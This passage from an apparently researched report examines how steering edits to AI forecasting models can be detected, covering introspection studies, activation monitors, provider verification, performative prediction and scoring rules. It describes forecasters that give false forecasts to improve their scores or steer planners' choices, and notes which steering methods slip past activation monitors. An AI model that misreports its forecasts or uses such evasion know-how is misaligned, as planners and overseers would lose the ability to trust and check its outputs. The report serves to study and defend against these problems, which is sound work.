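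The researchers then added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. They also converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the last few layers. A monitor that reads those layers could therefore detect an injection even when the model answers "no".

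The effect depends heavily on the prompt and the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Qwen did about as well when the prompt wrongly described the change as retraining, so it probably couldn't tell what kind of change the researchers had made. Injections also raised the probability of "yes" by up to 26 points on questions about common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids. An alarm of this kind might go off more easily on hard questions, and forecasting questions are usually hard.

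### How a model detects an injection

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, used 500 concepts to trace how Gemma3-27B detects an injected vector. By default, a set of features in the later layers pushes the model to answer "no" when asked about an injection. An injected vector activates many features just after the layer where it enters, and these suppress the later features, so the model can report the injection. When the researchers restored the later features to their normal values during steering, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied mostly on different components in later layers, which may be why a model can detect an injection but name the wrong concept, such as "apple".

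The ability appears to come from *direct preference optimisation*, a stage of training that uses pairs of answers to teach a model to favour the better one. The researchers tested versions of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B saved at different stages of training. Neither the base model nor the version trained to imitate good answers could tell injected trials from clean ones. Reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimisation. The researchers got a similar result when they did this training themselves, but training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability.

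Models can also detect more than they normally report. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. If an operator edits one forecast in a hundred, the modified model would raise about eight alarms per hundred forecasts, and only about 8% of them would be correct. A planner might prefer the original model, which misses most edits but is nearly always right when it reports one. Macar and colleagues also trained a constant vector that raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms.

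### Training models to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report steering and name the injected concept. The training used 500 concepts and included examples with no added vector or a random one, where the correct answer was that there was no injected concept. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. None of the models reported an injection when there was no vector.

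| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Concept named after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

The trained models learned to recognise steering in a particular family of directions, not steering in general. Fonseca Rivera and Africa built new vectors for Gemma with other methods and scaled them to the same size. Gemma detected at least 64% of those pointing in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% to 9% of those from three methods whose vectors pointed elsewhere. Someone who wanted to hide an edit could use one of those three methods. A detector that reads activations would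 also miss an edit that only discards unwanted samples.

Detecting an edit also did not help the models resist it. Researchers steered five models toward particular wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and training made the steering more successful in all five. Gemma gave the intended wrong answer 14.1% of the time before training and 39.6% after, while Qwen 2.5 32B went from 21.2% to 34.8%. Part of the increase is because strong steering often makes an untrained model produce nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. A forecaster trained this way could report that someone is steering it and still give the bridge 85%.

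The training had other harmful effects. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%. Gemma's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying only 90% of the change in weights kept Gemma's detection rate high but raised its mathematics score only to 33.2%. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite an injection, but do not know whether models trained this way would still detect injections well.

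### What do the reports show?

In Lindsey's test, "someone changed my activations" and "something unusual is happening" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated the two claims by adding a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt insisting that the model was obsessed with a concept. When the only choices were an injected thought or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought here too. When they could also choose a manipulated prompt, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models' success in the original test is no evidence that they are aware of interventions on their hidden states, because a general sensitivity to anything irregular would explain it.

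They also argue that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own states as states, not just react to them, so accurate reports would not be enough. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations become unusually large could be right every time without representing its own processing.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, respond with a harder task. They kept the text the same, injected a vector at one of ten positions or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models averaged 44% to 66% correct on injected trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. These figures are probably higher than for typical concepts, because the researchers used concepts that had worked well in earlier trials. The models did poorly when the researchers wrote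 the concept word into the text at one position instead of injecting a vector. This suggests that an odd word in the input is not enough to produce the report, though one odd word is a much milder disturbance than a prompt full of obsessive instructions.

Zou and colleagues also reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the model's report depends on that change and does not just translate it directly into words. The dispute is therefore partly about what "introspection" means. Singh and colleagues do not claim that models lack introspection, and expect training could teach a model to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

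Experiments with images support one of the sceptics' claims, that models often mistake the source of an injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into models that process both images and text. With a blank grey image, Gemma-3-27B correctly reported that a concept was injected, rather than in the image, in 35% of trials. With an unrelated object in the image, this fell to 3%. When the researchers injected concepts where the model processes the image, the model reported seeing the injected object in up to 62% of trials and hardly ever reported an injection. The same kind of injection made 87% of captions for real photographs mention an object that wasn't there.

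If forecasting models behave similarly, an edit where the model processes the site reports could have the same effect as a false report. The model might state that the steel has arrived and cite the reports as its source. Asking it about injected thoughts would not help detect the edit, but the planner could check the claim against the reports.

Singh and colleagues list evidence that would strengthen the case for introspection. The internal signal should respond to many kinds of abnormal processing, and other parts of the model should use it, for example to lower the model's stated confidence. Researchers should also separate the signal from its usual cues, for instance by testing unusually large activations without an intervention and interventions that leave activations at a normal size. A forecasting version could compare the model's responses to a steering vector for "the project goes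 well", an enthusiastic note in the prompt, and real good news about the steel. A model that monitored its own processing would report an intervention only in the case of the vector, and would move that forecast back toward the unedited figure.

A planner can use a model's report that something is unusual without settling this dispute. The planner can read the prompt, including any hidden instructions the operator discloses. If the prompt is ordinary, an edit becomes a more likely explanation for the report, even if the model gives the same report for strange prompts.

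### Self-correction under steering

Models occasionally recover from steering while they are still writing. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) gave five models 38 requests for explanations and steered them toward unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probabilities while a vector pushed it toward body positions. It started to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of cases, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The researchers saw no restarts in 7,892 answers written without steering.

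A model seems to restart its answer largely in response to the text already written. When the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. A steered model given the same kind of beginning corrected itself 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those corrections succeeded. But once a steered model had corrected itself, it stayed on topic better than its recent text alone could explain. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to watch for digressions raised the share of successful corrections to 14.8%.

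This probably offers little protection for forecasts. A paragraph about body positions is obviously out of place in an explanation of probability, but a forecast of 85% looks as normal as one of 70%, so nothing in the model's own text would prompt it to start again.

### Monitoring the activations

A monitor can read the model's activations instead of relying on its answers. *SteeringFrames* (2026) tested this on a model steered through small changes to its input, not through an internal edit. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, a monitor of the intended direction detected the steering on 91% to 100% of prompts. Monitors of random directions had median detection rates between 6% and 49%. Steering can also make a monitor fail. One direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but steering toward compliance made the harmful requests look harmless.

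Fonseca Rivera and Africa give a formula for how easy a known edit is to detect. If activations vary from prompt to prompt with covariance Σ, and their variation is roughly normal, the strength of the signal from adding αv is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

In a single dimension, how easily a monitor can detect an edit depends on the size of the edit divided by the standard deviation of the activations. With a threshold that allows 5% false alarms, a monitor would detect an edit of one standard deviation 26% of the time and an edit of three standard deviations 91% of the time.

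An edit to a forecast can be harder to detect than an injection of a word like "bread". Activations rarely move far toward "bread" in a discussion of bridges, so that injection stands out. But real good news about a project should move the activations in much the same direction as a vector for "the project goes well", so a monitor may be unable to distinguish a modest edit from an encouraging site report.

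A model may also be worse at reporting changes in its probabilities than at reporting injected words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a study that compared models' grammar judgments with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Keeping an unedited copy

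Whoever runs the model can avoid these difficulties by running it again with the edit switched off. Suppose the edited model gives the bridge 85% and the unedited copy gives 70%. The planner then knows, before the bridge opens, that the edit has added about 0.9 to the log-odds. Using outcomes alone, the planner would need results from about 40 such bridges to favour the unedited copy over the edited model by 20 to 1, if the unedited copy is right.

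The comparison shows how much the edit changed the forecast, but the planner needs actual outcomes to tell which forecast is better. Repeating the swap test with both versions would show whether the gap between their forecasts depends on the client.

A language model that writes out its reasoning may give a different figure each time, so the planner should compare averages. With 50 answers from each version and a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of 1.6 points, so a 5-point shift would be clear. For a world model, the planner can start both versions from the same observations and use the same actions and random numbers, as Yao and colleagues did.

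A log makes it possible to reconstruct each edit later. It should record the vector, its strength, the layer, the steps at which the edit was active, and any rule for discarding samples. It should also record who asked for the edit and which outcome they wanted, because that preference may otherwise show only in the choice of vector.

The unedited copy must also date from before any permanent changes. Macar and colleagues trained a constant vector into the model, where it acted like a steering vector that was always on. Someone could build in a vector for optimism the same way, and switching off the temporary edits would not remove it. Comparing a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short fingerprint of the file, with an earlier hash would reveal the change.

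Detecting an edit is harder when another company runs the model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) notes that customers normally see only the final text, and that rerunning a large model to check every answer takes too much computation. *DiFR* (2025) reduces the computation by having the customer replay only some of the answers on a trusted copy of the model. The replay uses the same random seed, which leaves the provider almost no freedom to change the output unnoticed. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assumes that the customer has no access to the weights but can query a trusted service running the same model. It also considers providers that recognise known test prompts and send them to the genuine model, so a planner should use ordinary forecasting questions for these checks.

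Other methods verify the computation itself. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers, together with their hashes. The customer recomputes a selected block in secure hardware and compares the results. If the edit acts inside one of a model's eight blocks, checking one random block per answer would have about a 93% chance of finding it within 20 answers.

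*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims for a proof that an answer came from the weights, hidden prompts and sampling rule the provider committed to. Anyone could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. The method tolerates a small share of computation that does not match, and a steering vector at a single layer might fall within that share unless the limit is strict.

To make any of these comparisons, the planner needs the full input, the exact model version, the sampling rule and, for an exact replay, the random seed. The planner also needs a trusted copy of the model, or an independent auditor who holds one. A proof that the provider ran its committed configuration doesn't rule out an edit, because that configuration could already include it. If the weights are secret, the auditor has to inspect them before the provider commits to them.

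## What if the forecast changes what it predicts?

When a forecast influences events, an edit to the model's internal states can be hard to detect, because the outcomes move toward the edited forecast. If someone then retrains the model on those outcomes, a small edit can change events by several times its own size. Influence can also give an unedited forecaster an incentive to misreport. Researchers have found several remedies, but most work through training or rewards, so they do not prevent an edit made afterwards.

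### Stable forecasts and optimal ones

A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A forecast's influence can also make it wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a traffic model that predicts which route will be fastest, leading so many drivers to take it that it becomes congested. Some public forecasts could have either effect. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), betting odds that favour a candidate can attract support, but they can also reduce turnout among supporters who think the election is already won.

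For a bank run, suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast for each of many similar banks, and depositors withdraw their money if a run looks likely. When the newspaper announces a probability r, let the actual probability of a run be

0.06 + 0.8r

Announcing 50% makes the probability 46%, and announcing 10% makes it 14%. Only a forecast of 30% is still correct after it is announced, because 0.06 + (0.8 × 0.30) = 0.30. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*.

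Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the outcomes that follow from using it, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged. For a single probability graded by a strictly proper scoring rule, this is the same as being a fixed point. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would score better on average when each is scored on the outcomes that follow from using it.

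The stable and optimal forecasts can differ, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The stable forecast is 75%, with an average Brier score of 0.188. The optimal forecast is 83%, although heads then comes up only 77% of the time. Its score is slightly better, at 0.183, because the coin has become more predictable. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for finding the optimal ones. An optimal forecast suits a company that only wants to reduce its losses. A planner who wants to know how likely an event is needs the stable forecast, because the optimal one gives the wrong probability.

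### How influence hides an edit

These calculations are inferences from the bank-run formula, not published results. Suppose the newspaper's model gives an accurate forecast of 30%, and someone who has bet against the banks adds an edit that raises it by 10 points. The newspaper announces 40%, and runs then happen 38% of the time. The forecast is off by only 2 points, although the edit has raised the frequency of runs by 8 points. Detecting this error with the method used for ordinary calibration tests would take about 3,600 outcomes, compared with about 140 if depositors ignored the forecast.

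Using outcomes to choose between the edited model and an unedited copy gives the wrong answer, because the newspaper announced the edited model's forecast of 40% and the announcement changed the outcomes. The actual rate was 38%, which is 2 points from the edited model's forecast and 8 points from the copy's 30%. After about 220 outcomes, the likelihood ratio will favour the edited model by 20 to 1. But the copy's forecast would have been right if the newspaper had announced it instead.

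Retraining makes the damage much worse. Suppose the newspaper retrains the model every year to match the latest frequency of runs, and the edit then adds 10 points to the retrained model's forecast.

| Year | Forecast announced | Frequency of runs | Visible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the edit | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| 1 | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| 2 | 48% | 44% | 4 points |
| 3 | 54% | 50% | 5 points |
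| 6 | 67% | 60% | 7 points |
| 11 | 76% | 67% | 9 points |
| Eventually | 80% | 70% | 10 points |

The full 10 points are visible only at the end, when runs have become 40 points more frequent. Adding a constant to the log-odds has a similar effect. If the constant also turns 30% into 40%, the forecast settles at about 75% and the frequency of runs at 66%.

Suppose the probability of the outcome is a + βr, where r is the forecast and β measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. The honest fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting probability, is r* = a/(1 − β). If β is between −1 and 1 and all the probabilities stay between 0 and 1, an edit that adds d to the forecast has the following results.

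| | Forecast announced | Frequency of the outcome | Visible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit without retraining | r* + d | r* + βd | (1 − β)d |
| Edit with repeated retraining | r* + d/(1 − β) | r* + βd/(1 − β) | d |

The second row comes from solving r = a + βr + d. As β approaches 1, the edit becomes harder to detect at first but does more damage after retraining. If β is negative, as with the congested road, the forecast's influence makes the edit easier to detect. With β = −0.5, a 10-point edit produces a 15-point error.

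The table assumes that the newspaper retrains the model's unedited output to match the outcomes, then adds the edit. If the edit is active during retraining, the model can learn to subtract 10 points, which returns the announced forecast to 30%.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the same kind of loop without an edit. In one example, the time people spend watching a video depends partly on its quality and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform promotes videos it expects people to watch. Hardt proves that two rounds of retraining are enough to calculate β. In the bank example, the announced forecast rises by 8 points and then by 6.4, so β = 6.4 / 8 = 0.8. But this method would count the edit as part of the stable signal, and would estimate a as 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.16, when the true value is 0.06.

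A planner who also records how often runs happen can avoid this mistake. Between the first and second years, the announcement rises by 8 points and the frequency of runs by 6.4, so β is 6.4/8, or 0.8. In the first year, the announcement accounts for 0.32 of the 0.38 frequency, leaving 0.06. Dividing that by 1 − β, or 0.2, gives an honest forecast of 30%. This method works only if the recorded frequencies are accurate and depositors react the same way every year. Hardt shows that if the influence or the stable signal changes over time, the planner can no longer work out β from successive rounds of retraining without further assumptions.

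Hardt also proves that a penalty on large predictions during training can stabilise a loop that would otherwise grow without limit. In the bank example, a penalty of strength 0.2 would limit the edit's effect, so the forecast would settle at 45% instead of 80%. But it would also distort the unedited forecast, which would settle at 15% while runs happened 18% of the time.

### When several forecasts would be correct

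Some situations have more than one fixed point. In a bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a run after an announcement of r is

r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

Announcing 10%, 60% or 90% makes that figure correct. The 60% is unstable, because a slightly lower announcement leads to fewer runs than announced, and a slightly higher one leads to more. If the newspaper keeps retraining its model, forecasts that start below 60% will settle at 10%, and those that start above it will settle at 90%.

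A temporary edit can move the forecast permanently from one fixed point to another. By this formula, if the forecast starts at 10% and an edit adds 10 points in every round of retraining, the newspaper will announce about 70% in the ninth round. If the engineers then remove the edit, the forecast will continue to rise to 90%. With an edit of 5 points, the forecast would stop rising at about 24%, then return to 10% once the edit was removed. The threshold is about 5.4 points, so edits of similar size can have very different effects.

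At 90%, the model is calibrated and no longer contains an edit. An unedited copy retrained on the same outcomes would also give 90%, so only a log of past edits could show that the model had been edited. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a more general form of this problem, in which a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that tests with limited computing power cannot distinguish from the true outcomes.

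Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger lies in the choice between fixed points, which are forecasts that become correct when announced. The influence itself is not the danger, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. Suppose a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure correct. A model that picks one of these figures makes a decision about the company's future, and it could learn to pick the one that suits some hidden goal.

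Heitzig's solution is to report a range determined by a fixed rule. In the simplest version, one end of the range is the probability of success if the model declines to answer. The other end is the fixed point that someone would reach by starting from that probability and asking repeatedly. If the startup has a 40% chance without a forecast, the range is 10% to 40%. This assumes that announcing a range never causes a more extreme reaction than announcing one of the values in it. Another version includes every fixed point and gives 10% to 90%.

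The rule determines the forecast from the model's estimates of how people will react, so an edit that changes those estimates can change the forecast even though the rule is still neutral. Suppose an edit adds 10 percentage points to each estimate, up to a maximum of 100%. By Heitzig's formula for the startup, the low fixed point then disappears from the model's calculations, and the simple rule gives a range of 50% to 100%.

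### Why proper scoring rules stop working

A forecaster that tries to get the best score may not report a fixed point even if there is only one. If t is the probability of the event after the announcement, the expected Brier penalty is

(r − t)² + t(1 − t)

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the unpredictability of the event. A forecaster that can influence the event can also reduce the second term by making the event more predictable.

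The same scoring rule can reward a forecaster for preventing bank runs in one case and for causing them in another. In the bank example with one fixed point, announcing 30% has an expected penalty of 0.21. Announcing 0% reduces the probability of a run to 6% and the expected penalty to 0.06, the lowest possible. That forecast is false, though it might benefit depositors. In the example with three fixed points, the best announcement is 100%. A run then follows 94.6% of the time, and the expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%.

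Weaker influence also causes errors. If β is 0.2 and the fixed point is still 30%, the best-scoring forecast is 23%, and the event happens 29% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem in every case. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

They also prove limits on the error. For a yes-or-no event scored with the Brier score, the error is at most β times the distance between the forecast and 50%. In the last example, this limit is 0.2 × 26.7 = 5.3 points, which is exactly the error. In simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the average error was 0.10, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138, where each error is a single distance that combines all five outcomes. The cases were simple and artificial, so they show that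 large errors are possible but not how common such errors are in practice.

For two outcomes, a scoring rule designed for this purpose can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a correct one, if the forecast's influence has a known limit. But such a rule makes the stakes very uneven. With a β of up to 0.5 and a target error of 0.01, it penalizes a small misreport near 67% about 360 times as heavily as one near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every scoring rule that achieves such accuracy has this kind of unevenness. The forecaster would also still prefer either the highest or the lowest fixed point. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the influence is weak, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence.

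These results apply to a forecaster that takes its own influence into account to improve its score. Ordinary training doesn't directly encourage this. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), for example, researchers rewarded a language model with five proper scoring rules. The training compared several forecasts of the same event with its one actual outcome, so it could not favour a forecast for changing that outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways the problem could still arise. A model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, developers might keep whichever models scored best in use, or a model trained on past events might behave differently once it can influence new ones.

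One alternative is to treat the outcome probabilities as given, choose the best forecast for them, observe the new probabilities and repeat. If this process settles, it reaches a fixed point without rewarding the model for choosing one over another. Bengio and colleagues also exclude the consequences of a deployed forecast from their predictor's training. But if there are several fixed points, a temporary edit can change where the process starts and therefore which one it reaches.

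### Forecasts for each possible action

A planner can avoid some of these problems by asking what would happen under each available action. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with Covid-19. Suppose policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above 50%, and distancing always prevents them. No single forecast can be correct, because a high one leads to few infections and a low one leads to many. But the conditional forecasts "many infections without distancing" and "few infections with distancing" are both correct whatever the policy makers decide.

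This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and nothing else links the two. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a planner knows only which variables can affect which others, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. The condition is hard to meet for a bank run, because the forecast acts through the decisions of thousands of depositors. The newspaper would have to forecast how likely a run is if a given number of them withdraw their money, and that number almost determines whether there is a run.

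A list of actions can also be too vague. In Hudson's example, a professor asks for a forecast of the meal at each nearby restaurant but doesn't specify what to order. A forecast of a disappointing meal might lead the professor to order something cheap, so the forecast can still influence the outcome.

Conditional forecasts also create a new incentive to lie. Suppose a contractor can use supplier A, which has a 50% chance of delivering on time, or supplier B, which has a 25% chance. If a forecaster reports both figures honestly, the contractor will choose A, and the forecaster's expected Brier penalty will be 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A a 20% chance, the contractor will choose B, and the expected penalty will fall to 0.19 because B's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast for A is never scored because the contractor doesn't use A.

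Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if the planner relies on a single forecaster and always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice. Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for a wider range of planner responses. They show that ordinary scoring rules can reward false forecasts even about the action the planner takes.

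Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show that a planner can strictly reward honest forecasts about every action only if it has some chance of taking each one. The planner can then divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the chosen action. If the contractor uses supplier A only 1% of the time, the score for a forecast about A is multiplied by 100 on those occasions. Every forecast then has the same weight on average, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice. But the planner must sometimes take an action that looks bad, which may be unacceptable if the action is dangerous.

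Chen and colleagues also consider asking an expert for a recommendation and rewarding the expert according to the result. This gives the expert a reason to recommend the best action, but not to give accurate probabilities. Boeken and colleagues show how to add an incentive for accuracy when the planner knows that the best action beats every other by some minimum amount. The planner adds a proper score that is too small to outweigh that difference. However, the planner must be able to put a value on each outcome, which is often difficult.

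Their other solution is to remove the reward for predictability. They subtract an estimate of the t(1 − t) term from the Brier penalty, so that on average only the error (r − t)² remains. For a forecast f and n similar cases, of which a share p had the outcome, the estimate is

(p − f)² − p(1 − p)/(n − 1)

The second term corrects for chance variation in the observed share. This method needs at least two observations for each action whose forecast it scores, and it works only if a correct forecast exists. It gives no incentive for honest forecasts about actions the planner never takes.

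### Scoring forecasters against each other

Hudson gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by using two or more forecasters. Each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the planner toward an action that is easier to predict, the others benefit equally, so it gains no advantage.

Suppose two forecasters give supplier A a 20% chance and supplier B the correct 25%. The contractor judges each supplier by the more favourable forecast and chooses B, so both forecasters score zero. If one of them changes its forecast for A to the correct 50%, the contractor will choose A. The honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is then 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest forecaster gains 0.09. An agreement between them to lie about A is therefore unstable.

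Hudson proves that, when no forecaster can gain by changing its report, the planner takes the best action and all forecasts about that action are honest. With two forecasters, this also holds for a planner who averages their forecasts, under a standard assumption about the planner's preferences. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee this. The main proofs assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities.

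Hudson also tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial task with eight actions and eight outcomes. He deliberately let the networks learn from their influence on the planner's choice. With ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the actions the planner took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the planner's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both overall accuracy and the planner's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it.

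### Would the remedies survive a later edit?

A scoring rule can shape what a model learns, or influence a forecaster trying to score well. An edit made after training changes the forecast directly, so none of these rules can make the edited model report the honest figure. Some of the methods would still make the edit easier to detect. None of these studies tested internal edits, so the following comparisons are inferences.

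Conditional forecasts, which predict the results of a given action, help most. If those results don't depend on the forecast, a 10-point edit to the forecast produces a 10-point error in the record, rather than the 2-point error in the bank example. Repeated retraining doesn't amplify the edit either, because the frequencies the model learns from stay the same.

This protection covers only the actions the planner takes. If an edit lowered supplier A's forecast from 50% to 20%, the contractor would never use A, so no outcome would correct the forecast, as with the untried concrete supplier. If the contractor instead chose A at random in 5% of cases, the contractor would need about 270 decisions on average to collect enough evidence against the false forecast.

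Zero-sum scoring can't detect an edit that both forecasters contain, because their scores remain equal. If only one contains it, the contractor can see that the forecasters disagree before choosing, but the outcome depends on how the contractor combines their forecasts. Suppose an edit raises one forecaster's figure for supplier B from 25% to 60%, while the other still gives 25%. A contractor who uses the more favourable forecast will choose B, even though A is better. One who averages them will get 42.5% for B and correctly choose A. The edit would have to raise B's figure above 75% to change this choice.

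Boeken and colleagues' corrected score would do little to help detect the edit in the bank example. It measures the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is only 0.0004 when the newspaper announces 40% and runs happen 38% of the time.

For events like bank runs, where conditioning is impractical, an experiment could separate the effect of the announcement from the error in the forecast. The newspaper could announce the edited 40% for a random half of the banks and the unedited 30% for the others. Runs would happen 38% of the time in the first group and 30% in the second, so the unedited forecast would prove correct when announced. The 8-point difference would show that β is 0.8. The experiment assumes that a run on one bank does not spread to others. It would also cause some of the runs it was meant to study, so it would be easier to justify for forecasts of traffic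 than for forecasts of bank runs.

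## What does internal editing do to safety plans built on honest predictors?

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building models that only predict, and leaving people or separate software to decide what to do. Editing such a model's internal states can undermine this plan by putting somebody's preferences back into the forecasts. Such edits might also help by changing assumptions that a user cannot change through the model's input.

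### Choosing what to condition on

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a large language model as a model of hidden causes and a "camera". The hidden causes are facts about the world, such as whether a builder has enough money. The camera is the process that turns some of those facts into data, which for a language model means collecting and filtering web pages. Given an observation, the model infers which hidden causes probably produced it, then predicts what the camera would show next. For example, if the observation is that people will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model infers that the treasure was probably there yesterday.

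Users get useful work from such a model by choosing what to condition on, and the main example is AI safety research. When Hubinger and colleagues gave an OpenAI model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the same title as a technical report from a research organisation, it at least appeared to attempt one. They also suggest conditioning on events that would give human researchers more time, such as a disaster that destroys computer chip factories. Users can do this without wanting the disaster, because they need only the model's prediction of what the researchers would write afterwards.

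The main danger is that the model may predict what a hostile AI would write instead of what a human would. An exceptionally strong chess game probably came from human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. The same could become true of research. Suppose a model gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI already exists and would produce whatever result the user asks to see. If humans have a 1 in 10 chance of producing that result, conditioning on it raises the probability of the hostile AI to about 1%. If humans have a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability rises to about 91%.

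Conditioning on the loss of the chip factories makes future AIs less likely, but it can't rule out one that already exists, because a user can condition only on what a camera could show, and a capable AI could fake that. Hubinger and colleagues therefore advise users to ask for no more than the model can do. They accept that their method will not safely produce anything beyond the ability of some group of humans. They also warn that a forecast may be self-fulfilling, and that the model may infer that its data come from a simulation whose operators can change what happens next. They doubt that conditioning can solve the simulation problem, because anything a user conditions on could also happen in a simulation.

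### Observing success or setting it by hand

This plan relies on the model reasoning backwards from an observation to its causes, and an edit may not make it do that. Suppose a bridge project has a 50% chance of full funding. Its chance of making good progress is 90% with full funding and 30% without. Its chance of opening on time is 90% if progress is good and 40% if progress is poor. Overall, it has a 70% chance of opening on time.

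An observation that the bridge opened on time should raise the model's estimated probability of funding from 50% to 61%. Now suppose someone instead sets "success" to true inside the model and cuts its link to progress, which causal theory calls an *intervention*. The estimate should then stay at 50%, because success no longer depends on funding. The table compares these cases with three possible effects of an edit that adds 1 to the log-odds.

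| | Funding | Good progress | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Model observes success | 61% | 77% | 100% |
| Someone sets success by hand | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| Edit favours success, and the other estimates adjust | 56% | 69% | 86% |
| Edit changes only the answer about success | 50% | 60% | 86% |
| Edit favours funding | 73% | 74% | 77% |

In Bigelow and colleagues' tests, steering acted like a changed prior. Real evidence about success would shift the log-odds in the same way, so the planner can't tell from the answer about success alone whether the model's estimate of the causes has changed too. The planner has to ask about funding as well. Bigelow and colleagues measured one answer at a time, so their results don't settle which of the last three rows steering resembles, and this may vary from vector to vector. Successful projects tend to have money,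 so a vector made from texts about them may raise the model's estimates of both funding and success.

The difference matters when more news arrives. If the city refuses to fund the bridge, the true chance of success falls to 55%. A model whose edit favoured funding would then correctly give 55%, because the news settles the question the edit had distorted, but a model whose edit favoured success would give 77%.

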